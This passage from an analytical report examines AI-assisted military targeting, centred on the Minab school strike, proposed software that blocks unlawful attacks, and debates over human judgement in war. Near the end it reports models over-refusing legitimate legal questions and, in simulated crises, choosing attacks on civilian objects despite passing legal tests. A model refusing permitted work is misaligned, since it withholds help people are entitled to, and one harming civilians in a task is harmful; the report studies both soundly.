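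Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. Two of CNN's three sources on the warnings said that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike on the school. All three are anonymous, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied their account in detail.

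If the account is right, the software correctly warned that the data was old, which it could do without understanding the law or recognising a school. But the warnings did not tell the commanders that children might be in the building. A warning that an entry is old does little to help commanders find the dangerous error if hundreds of other entries carry the same warning, and most of those sites may well have been military.

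The usual argument for letting a commander disregard a warning, that delay can kill people, is weak in this case because the building could not move and the United States chose the day the war began. The analysts had put such sites low on their list because they seemed less urgent, so postponing them would also have done the least harm. The campaign continued for months, which left plenty of time to return to them, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

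A commander might reply that surprise matters most on the first day, because ships and crews leave a base once the bombing starts. That could justify striking the known military parts of the base, but it does not explain why nobody could spend a few minutes comparing the rest of the compound with a recent photograph.

### The strike and the number of dead

The attack came shortly after the war began, when the school had called parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said it happened at about 10:45 a.m., but one father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He lost two sons, aged 7 and 8. Eight munitions experts who watched a video for the newspaper identified a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting a building near the school.

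Sources disagree about what the planners thought they were attacking. One person told The Washington Post that the planners had identified the school building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby, but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or the planners had mistaken the school for it. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, reported an initial finding that American forces were striking the neighbouring base, using coordinates that their headquarters had produced from outdated information. If the planners listed the school as a target, they misidentified it, but if they aimed at something next to it, they may have failed to count the children when they estimated the harm.

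The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 182 (168 children and 14 adults). O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), in an assessment last updated in October, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The lower figures seem safer to use, since two bodies outside the Iranian government arrived at almost the same number.

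The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, but Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An officer from outside Cooper's command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. The senators asked for an unclassified version by 20 July. President Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. By 26 November, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

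### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Albergotti's sources blamed people. In his account, published on 18 March, the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades, and analysts either missed the new walls or didn't record them. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites like this one. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because a closer study of the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

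Bloomberg's investigation in September reported a larger role for AI. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary for The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a misclassified site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

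AI did not create the original mistake. The false database entry was already years old when Maven suggested targets for this war, and people had missed several chances to correct it. But Maven could still have taken the entry, ranked it and passed it on with exact coordinates, which would have made a ten-year-old guess look like a new finding. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that feeding a model current and accurate data is the "biggest challenge".

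The disagreement is about what would have happened without the software. Planners working by hand would have had the same database. They might have prepared a shorter list and dropped a low-priority building, or they might have struck it anyway. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls the American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. These strikes show that American forces can make lethal identification errors without Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, fears that AI will make such errors more common because operators have so little time to review what the systems produce.

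Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake is plausible but incomplete. Software that compares images could probably have detected the new walls, but reviewers would have had to ask for a comparison, and his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for one. An AI system that only ranked the entries in the database would have repeated the error faster.

### Whether another arrangement would have spared the school

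None of the four arrangements would have reliably prevented this strike if it had relied on the same database.

| Arrangement | Result if it relied only on the targeting database | What might have spared the school |
|---|---|---|
| Broad block with human override | The attack goes ahead, because the entry describes a military site | A rule that blocks any target with an out-of-date entry |
| Narrow block fixed before launch | The attack goes ahead, because the entry does not mark a protected site | A separate, current list of schools |
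| Warnings only | The attack goes ahead if commanders ignore the warnings, as they reportedly did | A warning that identified the building as a school |
| Unaided human judgement | The attack goes ahead if reviewers trust the entry | A fresh look at recent images |

Arkin's governor would have tested its prohibitions against statements such as "target is close to a school". If it had drawn those statements from the database, it would have treated this one as false and permitted the attack. The operator might then have been more confident in the attack than before, because a machine built to enforce the laws of war had permitted it.

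MinAI would have had a different problem, because a school does not normally carry a protected symbol. The missile could have turned away only if its list of protected coordinates included the school, so someone would have had to compile that list from a better source than the targeting database. Public maps and business listings might have been enough. They would be useful as a second source because their mistakes would probably differ from the database's.

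A broad block could also have used the age of the entry, apparently the one thing the databases recorded correctly. The rule would bar anyone from attacking a fixed site in a planned operation until someone had checked the site against images from, say, the past 90 days. The software would only compare two dates, so it would need no legal judgement or image recognition. If CNN's account is correct, this rule would have stopped the strike unless somebody overrode it.

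Somebody might well have overridden a block. The existing system already required a senior officer to approve each target, so in practice it resembled a block with an easy override. Commanders willing to disregard the warnings for speed might also have released every blocked target at once. A block would make a difference only if overriding it were harder than approving a target was. An override could require a separate decision for each target, with a written reason and the consent of someone outside the chain of command. A low-priority building that can wait may not need an override, since staff can remove the block by doing the check.

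The strongest objection is that such a rule could have halted much of the opening attack, because so many entries were old. Analysts could not update thousands of records in time, and some of those sites may have held weapons that threatened American troops. But a rule limited to low-priority fixed sites would have avoided most of this problem. The rocket launcher in the schoolyard is a good reason to let a commander act against a machine's advice within seconds, but not to give the same freedom to people who have had weeks to prepare a list.

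The only person known to have caught the error before the strike was an analyst, which counts in favour of unaided judgement. But the people who later reviewed the site missed it. Better software might have helped them simply by showing them the analyst's note.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how American commanders responded to the strike with more AI and more review. Cooper's command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Smart System. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian or military use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone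 authorises a strike.

A warning of this kind could be much better than a message that an entry is old. If Maven had flagged that an entry described a naval facility while recent images showed a playground, a commander would have had a specific reason to stop and would have found it much harder to cite expediency afterwards. There are no public figures on how often the new flags are right, how many appear each day or how often commanders act on them.

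Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, so a commander can still approve one it has flagged. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If an analyst accepts a flag and drops the target from this week's list, but nobody corrects the database entry, the same site could return in the next war plan. That would repeat the failure of 2019, when someone knew the truth but the database was not updated.

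Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of an operation afterwards, because the military then cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The aftermath of the Minab strike gives this worry some support. Cohen reports that the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, but as of early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts normally examine all the available intelligence. An American official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources disagreed, and said the command had restricted the information from its interviews to a handful of officers, although that information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

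Lewis also told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The changes to Maven suggest that engineers could add some of these features within months once someone asked.

### Maven's first years in Syria and Somalia

Maven had been in use for more than eight years when the Iran war began, which should make it possible to judge whether better information for commanders leads to fewer civilian deaths. Shabibi tried to judge this for Somalia in his investigation for Airwars, published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. He found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

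The journalist Katrina Manson reported in a 2026 book on Maven that the American military introduced the project's algorithms in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by its special forces. It had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The date let Shabibi compare civilian harm before and after Maven's introduction. He could not compare strikes with and without Maven, because the military keeps the number of Maven-aided strikes secret.

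This makes it very hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of American policy. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules and a faster campaign could have raised civilian deaths on their own, and Maven could have prevented some deaths even as the total rose. The official who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time, so Somalia is also a poor guide to how the system would work under tighter control.

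So the study cannot show that Maven caused the increase, but it counts against the confident claim that AI makes strikes safer, because a large improvement might have been visible even in crude figures. Supporters of the technology have not published a better comparison.

A machine that only informs people can still contribute to civilian harm, as one case from Syria shows. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

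If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but gave the commander no information about who was in it. A person made the decision, but would have had nothing to decide if Maven had not found the vehicle. Software that is better at finding possible targets than at recognising civilians will increase the number of such decisions, even if commanders judge each one as carefully as before. To find out whether this has happened, researchers would need the military's record of which strikes used Maven, along with the casualties from each.

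## The case for leaving legal and moral judgement to people

Better data and more specific warnings might have saved the school in Minab. Some lawyers and philosophers think that even with perfect data, a machine should not decide what the laws of war permit, even provisionally. A block is a provisional decision because it stands until someone lifts it. But most of the arguments for this view come from the debate about autonomous weapons, and may not count against a machine that can only stop fire.

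### The freedom to spare a lawful target

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held his fire partly because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The soldier was a lawful target, but no law required Orwell to shoot him.

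Michael Walzer retold the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and two law professors in Israel have since used it in an argument against autonomous weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that such weapons would obey the laws of war at least as well as people do. They object anyway, for these reasons:

1. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. They set a minimum of restraint, and an army may always show more.
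2. People sometimes do show more, and rightly. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or for no clear reason.
3. A weapon built to attack whatever the law allows cannot do this. Once someone has launched it without keeping control, the fate of any lawful target it finds is fixed.
4. The freedom to hold fire is part of human dignity. It gives soldiers some control over what they do, and it gives the people they aim at some hope of mercy.
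5. Replacing the soldier with the machine therefore destroys something valuable, even if the machine never breaks the law.

Few people dispute that the law permits attacks without requiring them. But soldiers also take orders, and Arkin's governor treats an order such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" as an obligation. In practice, commanders hold much of the freedom to spare a target.

The claim that a machine cannot show restraint is weaker, because engineers can program it to. Arkin's prototype spared soldiers at a funeral whom the law may well have allowed it to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their case would weaken if machines copied human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. They add that programmed mercy would still follow preset rules. A rule about cemeteries would spare everyone near one, but nobody would think to write a rule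 to spare a man because he was holding up his trousers.

People also depart from prescribed conduct out of anger or cruelty. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, complains that critics of machine killing compare the machine with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive. But it is hard to see why a soldier's whim should matter more than the lives a more careful machine might save. They accept that autonomous weapons could be justified if they greatly reduced the suffering in war, so their argument is a reason to require stronger evidence from supporters of these weapons, but not to rule them out.

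Shany and Shereshevsky also have a worry that doesn't depend on dignity, which is that machines could make a war far more destructive without anyone breaking a rule. People attack lawful targets selectively, whereas machines might constantly attack every lawful target they could find.

None of this is an argument against letting software block attacks that people order. Software that could lock Orwell's rifle but never fire it would have left him just as free to let the man run. Shany and Shereshevsky reach a similar conclusion about decision-support systems. People who defer to such a system presumably trust it to judge whether a target is lawful, and they can still choose to spare a lawful one.

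Arkin's complete robot is more troubling, because its controller proposes the attacks and a standing order can be enough to authorise them. Giving an operator a stop button would satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky's definition of meaningful human control, which requires that a person be able to intervene during the engagement. But the operator would have to notice the running man to spare him.

With MinAI, people have to show any mercy of this kind before launch, as they do with many ordinary bombs. Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, urges the American military to define human judgement across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. By that standard, MinAI does not remove any human judgement.

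Another version of the dignity argument concerns the person under attack. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity", according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. A block also turns people into data when it classifies them as surrendering or not, but this hardly insults their dignity, because it uses the data only to give them an extra chance of survival. If it misses a surrender, a person has still made the decision to fire.

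### Why the legal judgement might also belong to people

Orwell's choice went beyond what the law required. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people must also decide what the law allows.

The laws of war need interpretation in each new situation, unlike the fixed rules that let computers master chess. Asaro's example is a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian's act counts as taking part only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. To apply these tests to a man loading crates onto a fighter's lorry, someone has to know what is in the crates, what will happen to them and why he is helping.

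Asaro considers human judgement an essential part of justice, so a program that usually gave the right answer would not satisfy him. In his view, the right to due process includes the right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding. He argues that a commander can delegate authority to another responsible person but not to a machine, however well it performs.

The argument fits a courtroom better than a battlefield, where nobody gives the target a hearing. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to a United Nations meeting of experts, tries to apply it to the battlefield by comparing a modern army to a government office that has power over individuals. Officials must consider each case on its merits and may not commit themselves to a decision in advance. Lieblich interprets the duty of "constant care" in Article 57 as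 a similar duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. On this reading, using an autonomous weapon breaches the duty because its programmers have already made the decision.

Asaro's principle applies only to machines that "initiate" lethal force. He rejects Arkin's governor as a justification for autonomous weapons, but says that software should advise soldiers if it distinguishes civilians from fighters better than people do. Software that blocks an attack does more than advise, but it doesn't start one, so it seems compatible with his principle.

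Lieblich's argument applies more directly to blocks. In reply to suggestions that a robot be programmed to freeze in situations too complex for it, he argues that recognising such a situation already requires discretion. Similarly, someone who writes a block decides in advance which attacks to stop. But the duty he describes protects individuals from an army's power, and a block restrains that power. The people with the most reason to object to a block would be those who needed the attack for their protection.

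### Who answers for the deaths

Arkin's responsibility advisor was partly a reply to Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try. He argues that the programmers could not predict what a machine that learns would do, that the commanding officer did not control its choice, and that punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer.

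Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too immature to answer for their crimes.

If a machine can only block attacks, a person has ordered every attack that goes ahead, so there is always someone to question about it. People may also die if the machine wrongly blocks an attack, but in that case the enemy kills them.

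Part of Sparrow's argument still applies, because he sees a version of the problem even when people make the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is to blame for an attack based on a wrong label. A commander who relies on a governor's silence is in a similar position, so the people who built and tested the governor may share the blame, as they may after an override.

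Sparrow also predicts that armies will gradually give up human approval, because battles are getting faster and enemies can cut radio links. This is a reason to be cautious about broad blocks. If software can reliably identify every forbidden attack, an army under pressure may be tempted to let it approve the rest. MinAI carries less of this risk, because looking for red crosses and white flags is obviously not a full legal review.

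### A Ranger's account of his own mistake

Ramos (2026) makes a soldier's case for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published that October by the Modern War Institute at West Point. He describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when his Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages showed that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

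He thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. But he wants the machine only to inform the decision. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier can infer intent, whereas software can only match patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open sea.

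His story is good evidence for the value of warnings and of a person who accepts responsibility, but weaker evidence for human judgement, since an experienced leader who understood the situation still made the wrong decision. All his sources agreed, so a machine relying on them might have reached the same conclusion. A block linked to the positions of friendly troops might have prevented the mistake, but one that enforced only the laws of war probably would not have, because those laws do not forbid an army from accidentally shooting its own soldiers.

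### How a block could weaken the people who use it

A block leaves people free to refuse an attack, but it may change how they use that freedom. A commander who reads "not blocked" as "lawful" may treat "lawful" as reason enough to attack. Such a commander could still spare the man holding up his trousers, but might no longer consider it. A block also takes over part of a role that used to rest on human judgement. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that autonomous weapons deserve scrutiny because they take over that role, even if they do not decide as people do.

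*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. A commander who watches fifty strikes a day pass a legal check might be dehumanised in a similar way.

Shany and Shereshevsky would probably worry less about this. They care about the formal ability to refuse, and they point out that courts hold soldiers responsible even when comrades and commanders put them under great pressure. Asaro also requires that the person have training, adequate information and time to think, and says that someone who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

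The difference matters at the speed of current operations. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer with ten seconds to decide on each strike would be formally free to refuse, but would not meet Asaro's conditions.

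Defenders of blocks can reply that a military lawyer's approval may be just as reassuring, yet nobody wants to abolish legal advice. Careful design could also help. MinAI does not declare attacks lawful, so its display could show "no listed symbol detected" instead of "permitted". Arkin's system can remind operators that no order requires the attack. An army could make commanders record their reasons for a strike before they see the machine's result.

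Commanders may also lose some of their skill at judging strikes. Suppose 20 of the proposed strikes a commander reviews each year are doubtful. If a machine removes 15 of those first, the commander practises on only the five it missed, and may be less prepared for them than before. Asaro also warns that automating the laws of war would probably undermine their role in guiding human conduct.

The officer could instead judge every strike before the machine checks it. The officer would then see all 20 hard cases and could learn from each strike the machine blocked, provided it explained its reasons, as Arkin's governor does. Armies could also hold exercises with the machine switched off. But these measures take time, and armies want such software partly to save time.

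Another objection is that a program has to be written to follow one view of the law even where lawyers disagree. The 2009 Red Cross guidance that Asaro discusses also called for the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. This could require soldiers to capture a fighter when they could do so safely. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance. Suppose soldiers could safely capture an enemy fighter swimming alone in a river. A program based on the Red Cross view would stop them from shooting him, while one based on the opposing view would allow it. The soldiers might never learn that lawyers disagree, and every unit with the same software would get the same answer until someone changed the code.

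Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, sees advantages in having to choose. In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), a post for the Lieber Institute, she argues that writing such software may force officials to agree on which law applies, let people outside the Defense Department take part in the decision, and make military decisions easier to audit. But she has in mind software that predicts facts, such as whether a person is holding a weapon in a hostile pose, and leaves lawyers to apply the law afterwards. Her argument therefore supports software that warns soldiers better than software that blocks their actions. A sensible compromise would be to block actions only where the law is settled. For the man in the river, the software could warn the soldiers that they may be legally required to capture him and that lawyers disagree.

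### If the machine proved more lawful than people

The opposite challenge is to explain why anyone should be able to overrule a machine that follows the law better than people do. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects well-designed autonomous weapons to make the use of force more ethical. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, describe a camp that judges such weapons by their results and would encourage their use if they protected people better. By that standard, it seems perverse to let a tired officer overrule a more reliable machine.

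But an officer can overrule the machine either by stopping an attack it permits or by releasing one it blocks. Stopping an attack doesn't require better legal judgement than the machine's, because the laws of war do not oblige anyone to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument strongly supports the power to stop an attack, but gives no support to the power to release a blocked one. Orwell was free to spare someone, whereas an officer who releases a correctly blocked attack breaks the law.

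Asaro's principle does not support letting people lift a machine's block on an attack either. It requires a person to approve every attack, and that requirement would still be met if nobody could lift the block. According to Lieblich, people who reject autonomous weapons on principle have to accept more civilian deaths if the machines really are better at sparing civilians. A block that nobody could lift avoids this problem because people would still make every decision to attack, and civilians would also benefit from the machine's accuracy.

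The best reason for officers to keep the power to release attacks the machine has blocked is that they may be able to tell when it is wrong. We can't judge whether they can from the machine's average accuracy alone. Suppose it blocks 1,000 attacks and is right about 990 of them. Officers who release 30, including all 10 that were lawful, also release 20 unlawful attacks. Officers with live information that the machine lacks might release only 12, of which 9 are lawful. The second group has a much better claim to this power, especially if those 9 attacks protect a town under fire.

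To justify removing the release, supporters of the machine would need to show that its blocks are right more often than officers' decisions to override them. They would have to test the machine in realistic combat, against an enemy trying to deceive it, and compare it with trained people who have the same information and enough time. There is little evidence of this kind so far. Shabibi's Somalia investigation is not such evidence, because the software there informed people and did not block attacks. Supporters would also need an agreed standard for disputed cases, since nobody can measure whether the machine or the officers are more lawful while lawyers disagree about the law.

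Those who would leave legal judgement entirely to people need to show that giving a machine the power to block attacks makes human decisions worse, by enough to outweigh the unlawful attacks it stops. They could compare commanders who have such a machine with commanders who don't, counting how many unlawful attacks each group approves and how often each spares someone it could lawfully have killed. Decisions to spare someone would be hard to count, because an attack that nobody orders leaves little evidence.

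## Whether machines can recognise an unlawful attack

A machine has to recognise an unlawful attack before it can warn about it or block it. For some rules, this only requires comparing two sets of coordinates, which machines do very well if the data is right. Other rules require weighing, for example, the lives of a family against the value of a bridge. It is much less clear that a machine can do that, because even experts disagree about the answers.

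### Matching a location to a list

The easiest task is to check whether a target is on a protected site or dangerously close to one. The program needs the target's position, the site's outline, and the distance at which the weapon could damage the site. It should increase that distance to allow for errors in both locations. If the target's coordinates could be off by 10 metres and a hospital's by 20, the program should add 30 metres.

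Recognising an unlawful attack doesn't require a camera, and existing software displays much of the information needed. According to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopedia article, the Maven Smart System can show places on the no-strike list and draws blue boxes around no-strike zones.

Keeping the list correct is much harder, because a satellite image often doesn't show who uses a building. The database entry for the site in Minab had been wrong for years. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spoke in a documentary. According to the analyst, internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but staff updated them far more slowly and had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential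 targets in Iran. Even if staff had followed the rules, a school could have opened between two reviews.

Software may help to fill these gaps. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection has developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, which a defence official quoted by The Intercept (2026) called a "better layer of protection". In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write that an AI assistant reportedly cut the time to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. They caution that nobody has independently verified the figure and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

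### Recognising a marked hospital

To recognise a marked hospital, a machine must detect an emblem, identify which building it is on and establish whether it is genuine. A camera is often enough for the first two tasks. Devitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a field hospital. They describe the recognition tasks in MinAI as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible", and give emblems as a simple example.

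How easily a weapon can recognise a cross on a roof depends on its camera and its distance from the building. Suppose the camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 30-degree field of view. At 5 kilometres, a three-metre cross would be about two pixels wide, which is too small to recognise. At 1 kilometre it would be about 11 pixels wide, which might be enough, but a bomb travelling at 250 metres per second would have only four seconds left to turn away. A zoom lens with a one-degree field of view would make the cross about 66 pixels wide at 5 kilometres, but the camera would have to be pointing at the right roof.

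Software also has to learn from suitable images. Hinck and colleagues wanted equal numbers of day and night images, showing fighters and non-fighters in many different situations, but in 2023 these still had to be collected. There are few published error rates for weapons that look for emblems in combat conditions, so it is hard to tell whether such a weapon would miss one marked hospital in a hundred or one in five.

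### Detecting surrender and injury

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, provided they do not commit a hostile act or try to escape. A machine therefore has to determine what people intend and what they are still able to do. It can detect raised hands or a white flag, but a soldier lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious, asleep or taking aim.

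*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes rescue robots that use sound and images taken from several angles to look for injuries to the head, trunk and limbs, severe bleeding, breathing trouble and signs of alertness in the eyes. Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, do part of the analysis. The team adapted existing models because large sets of labelled casualty images are scarce.

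Recognising a wounded person would usually be harder for a weapon than for a rescue robot. The robot can approach a casualty, look from several sides and listen for breathing, whereas a missile may have a few seconds of video from one direction. The weapon would also have to determine whether the law protects a person, which is different from whether the person is injured. A soldier with a broken leg may still be firing, and an unconscious soldier may have no visible wound. Even an excellent medical classifier would therefore need further training and tests before a weapon could use it to identify people the law protects.

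### Judging whether someone is taking part in the fighting

Under the Red Cross tests that Asaro discusses, whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting depends on the effects and purpose of what the person is doing. Finding a rifle in an image does not settle this, because a farmer may carry one to guard livestock and a man directing mortar fire may hold only a phone. The evidence may come from intercepted calls, informants and days of observation, and much of it will be incomplete or contradictory.

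Language models are a natural candidate for combining such reports. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. Each model had to draft a plan as a military commander and received a score from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops.

All nine models did worse against insurgents than in wars between states. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.93 in wars between states, 0.81 in insurgencies, and 0.75 in conflicts that mix open fighting with less visible methods. Li and colleagues blame this partly on how hard it is to identify fighters who wear no uniform. The evidence is indirect, since the score measures the quality of the whole plan rather than how often the model mistook a civilian for a fighter.

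The tests with poor information matter more for a legal check. Removing 40% of the sentences describing a scenario lowered Claude's overall score from 0.84 to 0.74, and removing 60% lowered it to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the details with contradictory ones did more damage, lowering the score to 0.48. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other instead of becoming more cautious.

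A checker that chooses between conflicting reports could approve an attack on a man loading crates because one informant called him a fighter, even if another said he worked for a baker. Designers could instead require the software to list the conflicting reports and return "undetermined". That would produce more warnings, but staff would know which fact to check.

### What language models know about the laws of war

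Armed forces have begun to give their staff language models. The University of Amsterdam, which researches AI legal assistants for the military, reports that American officers must use a service called GenAI.mil and that the Dutch forces have their own model, DefGPT. Several research teams have tested how well such models know the law, and the results varied greatly with the task.

In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado sent eight models 322 openly unlawful requests, such as how to terrorise a local population into submission. The models refused between 89% and 100% of them. The share they refused with a reason ranged from 8% to 80%, depending on the model. A short instruction to mention the relevant law raised this to between 32% and 98%, which suggests that designers could easily make warnings more informative. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the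 refusals fragile and notes that the violations were easy to recognise. A real proposal to bomb a misidentified school would look like any other strike request.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One sample question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly by repeating the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 90%, so the questions do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

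Some models refused to answer legitimate questions, apparently because words such as "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. This was rare, but designers of a legal checker would have to decide how the system should handle a refusal. Treating it as a warning adds a false alarm, while ignoring it may let an attack go ahead unchecked.

Models do worse when they have to obey the law while pursuing another goal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had three models play governments in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. The average number of civilian deaths the models were willing to risk rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 later. The third model, GPT-4o, refused 99% of the unlawful requests from Mavi and colleagues and scored 95% on the questions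 from Johns and colleagues, so its ability to apply the rules in those tests did not ensure that it followed them in the simulations.

In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6's plans complied with the law in 92% of the relevant decisions, GPT-5.4 Pro's in 89% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 85%. The plans of three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 39%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%. Li and colleagues found that models usually broke a rule because they had not noticed it applied. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

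The small models matter because a drone or missile may have to work without a radio link. They took between 17 and 31 seconds per decision, and compressing them to run faster made them comply with the law much less often. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fell from 31% compliance to 7.5%. A weapon in its last few seconds of flight would do better with a simple image detector and a list of coordinates.

Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and the companies have since released more capable models that would probably score higher. But scores would still depend heavily on the type of test. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested models on realistic scenarios that lawyers and other professionals had annotated. The scenarios concerned human rights law, a neighbouring field, and the overall scores were 0.34 to 0.58, far below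 those on *ARMOR 2025*.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

A programmer might try to write the rule on proportionality as a formula. An attack is excessive if *H* > *k* × *A*, where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the anticipated military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Arkin's table of military necessity and collateral damage was a simple version of this, in which the boundaries between levels implied a value of *k*.

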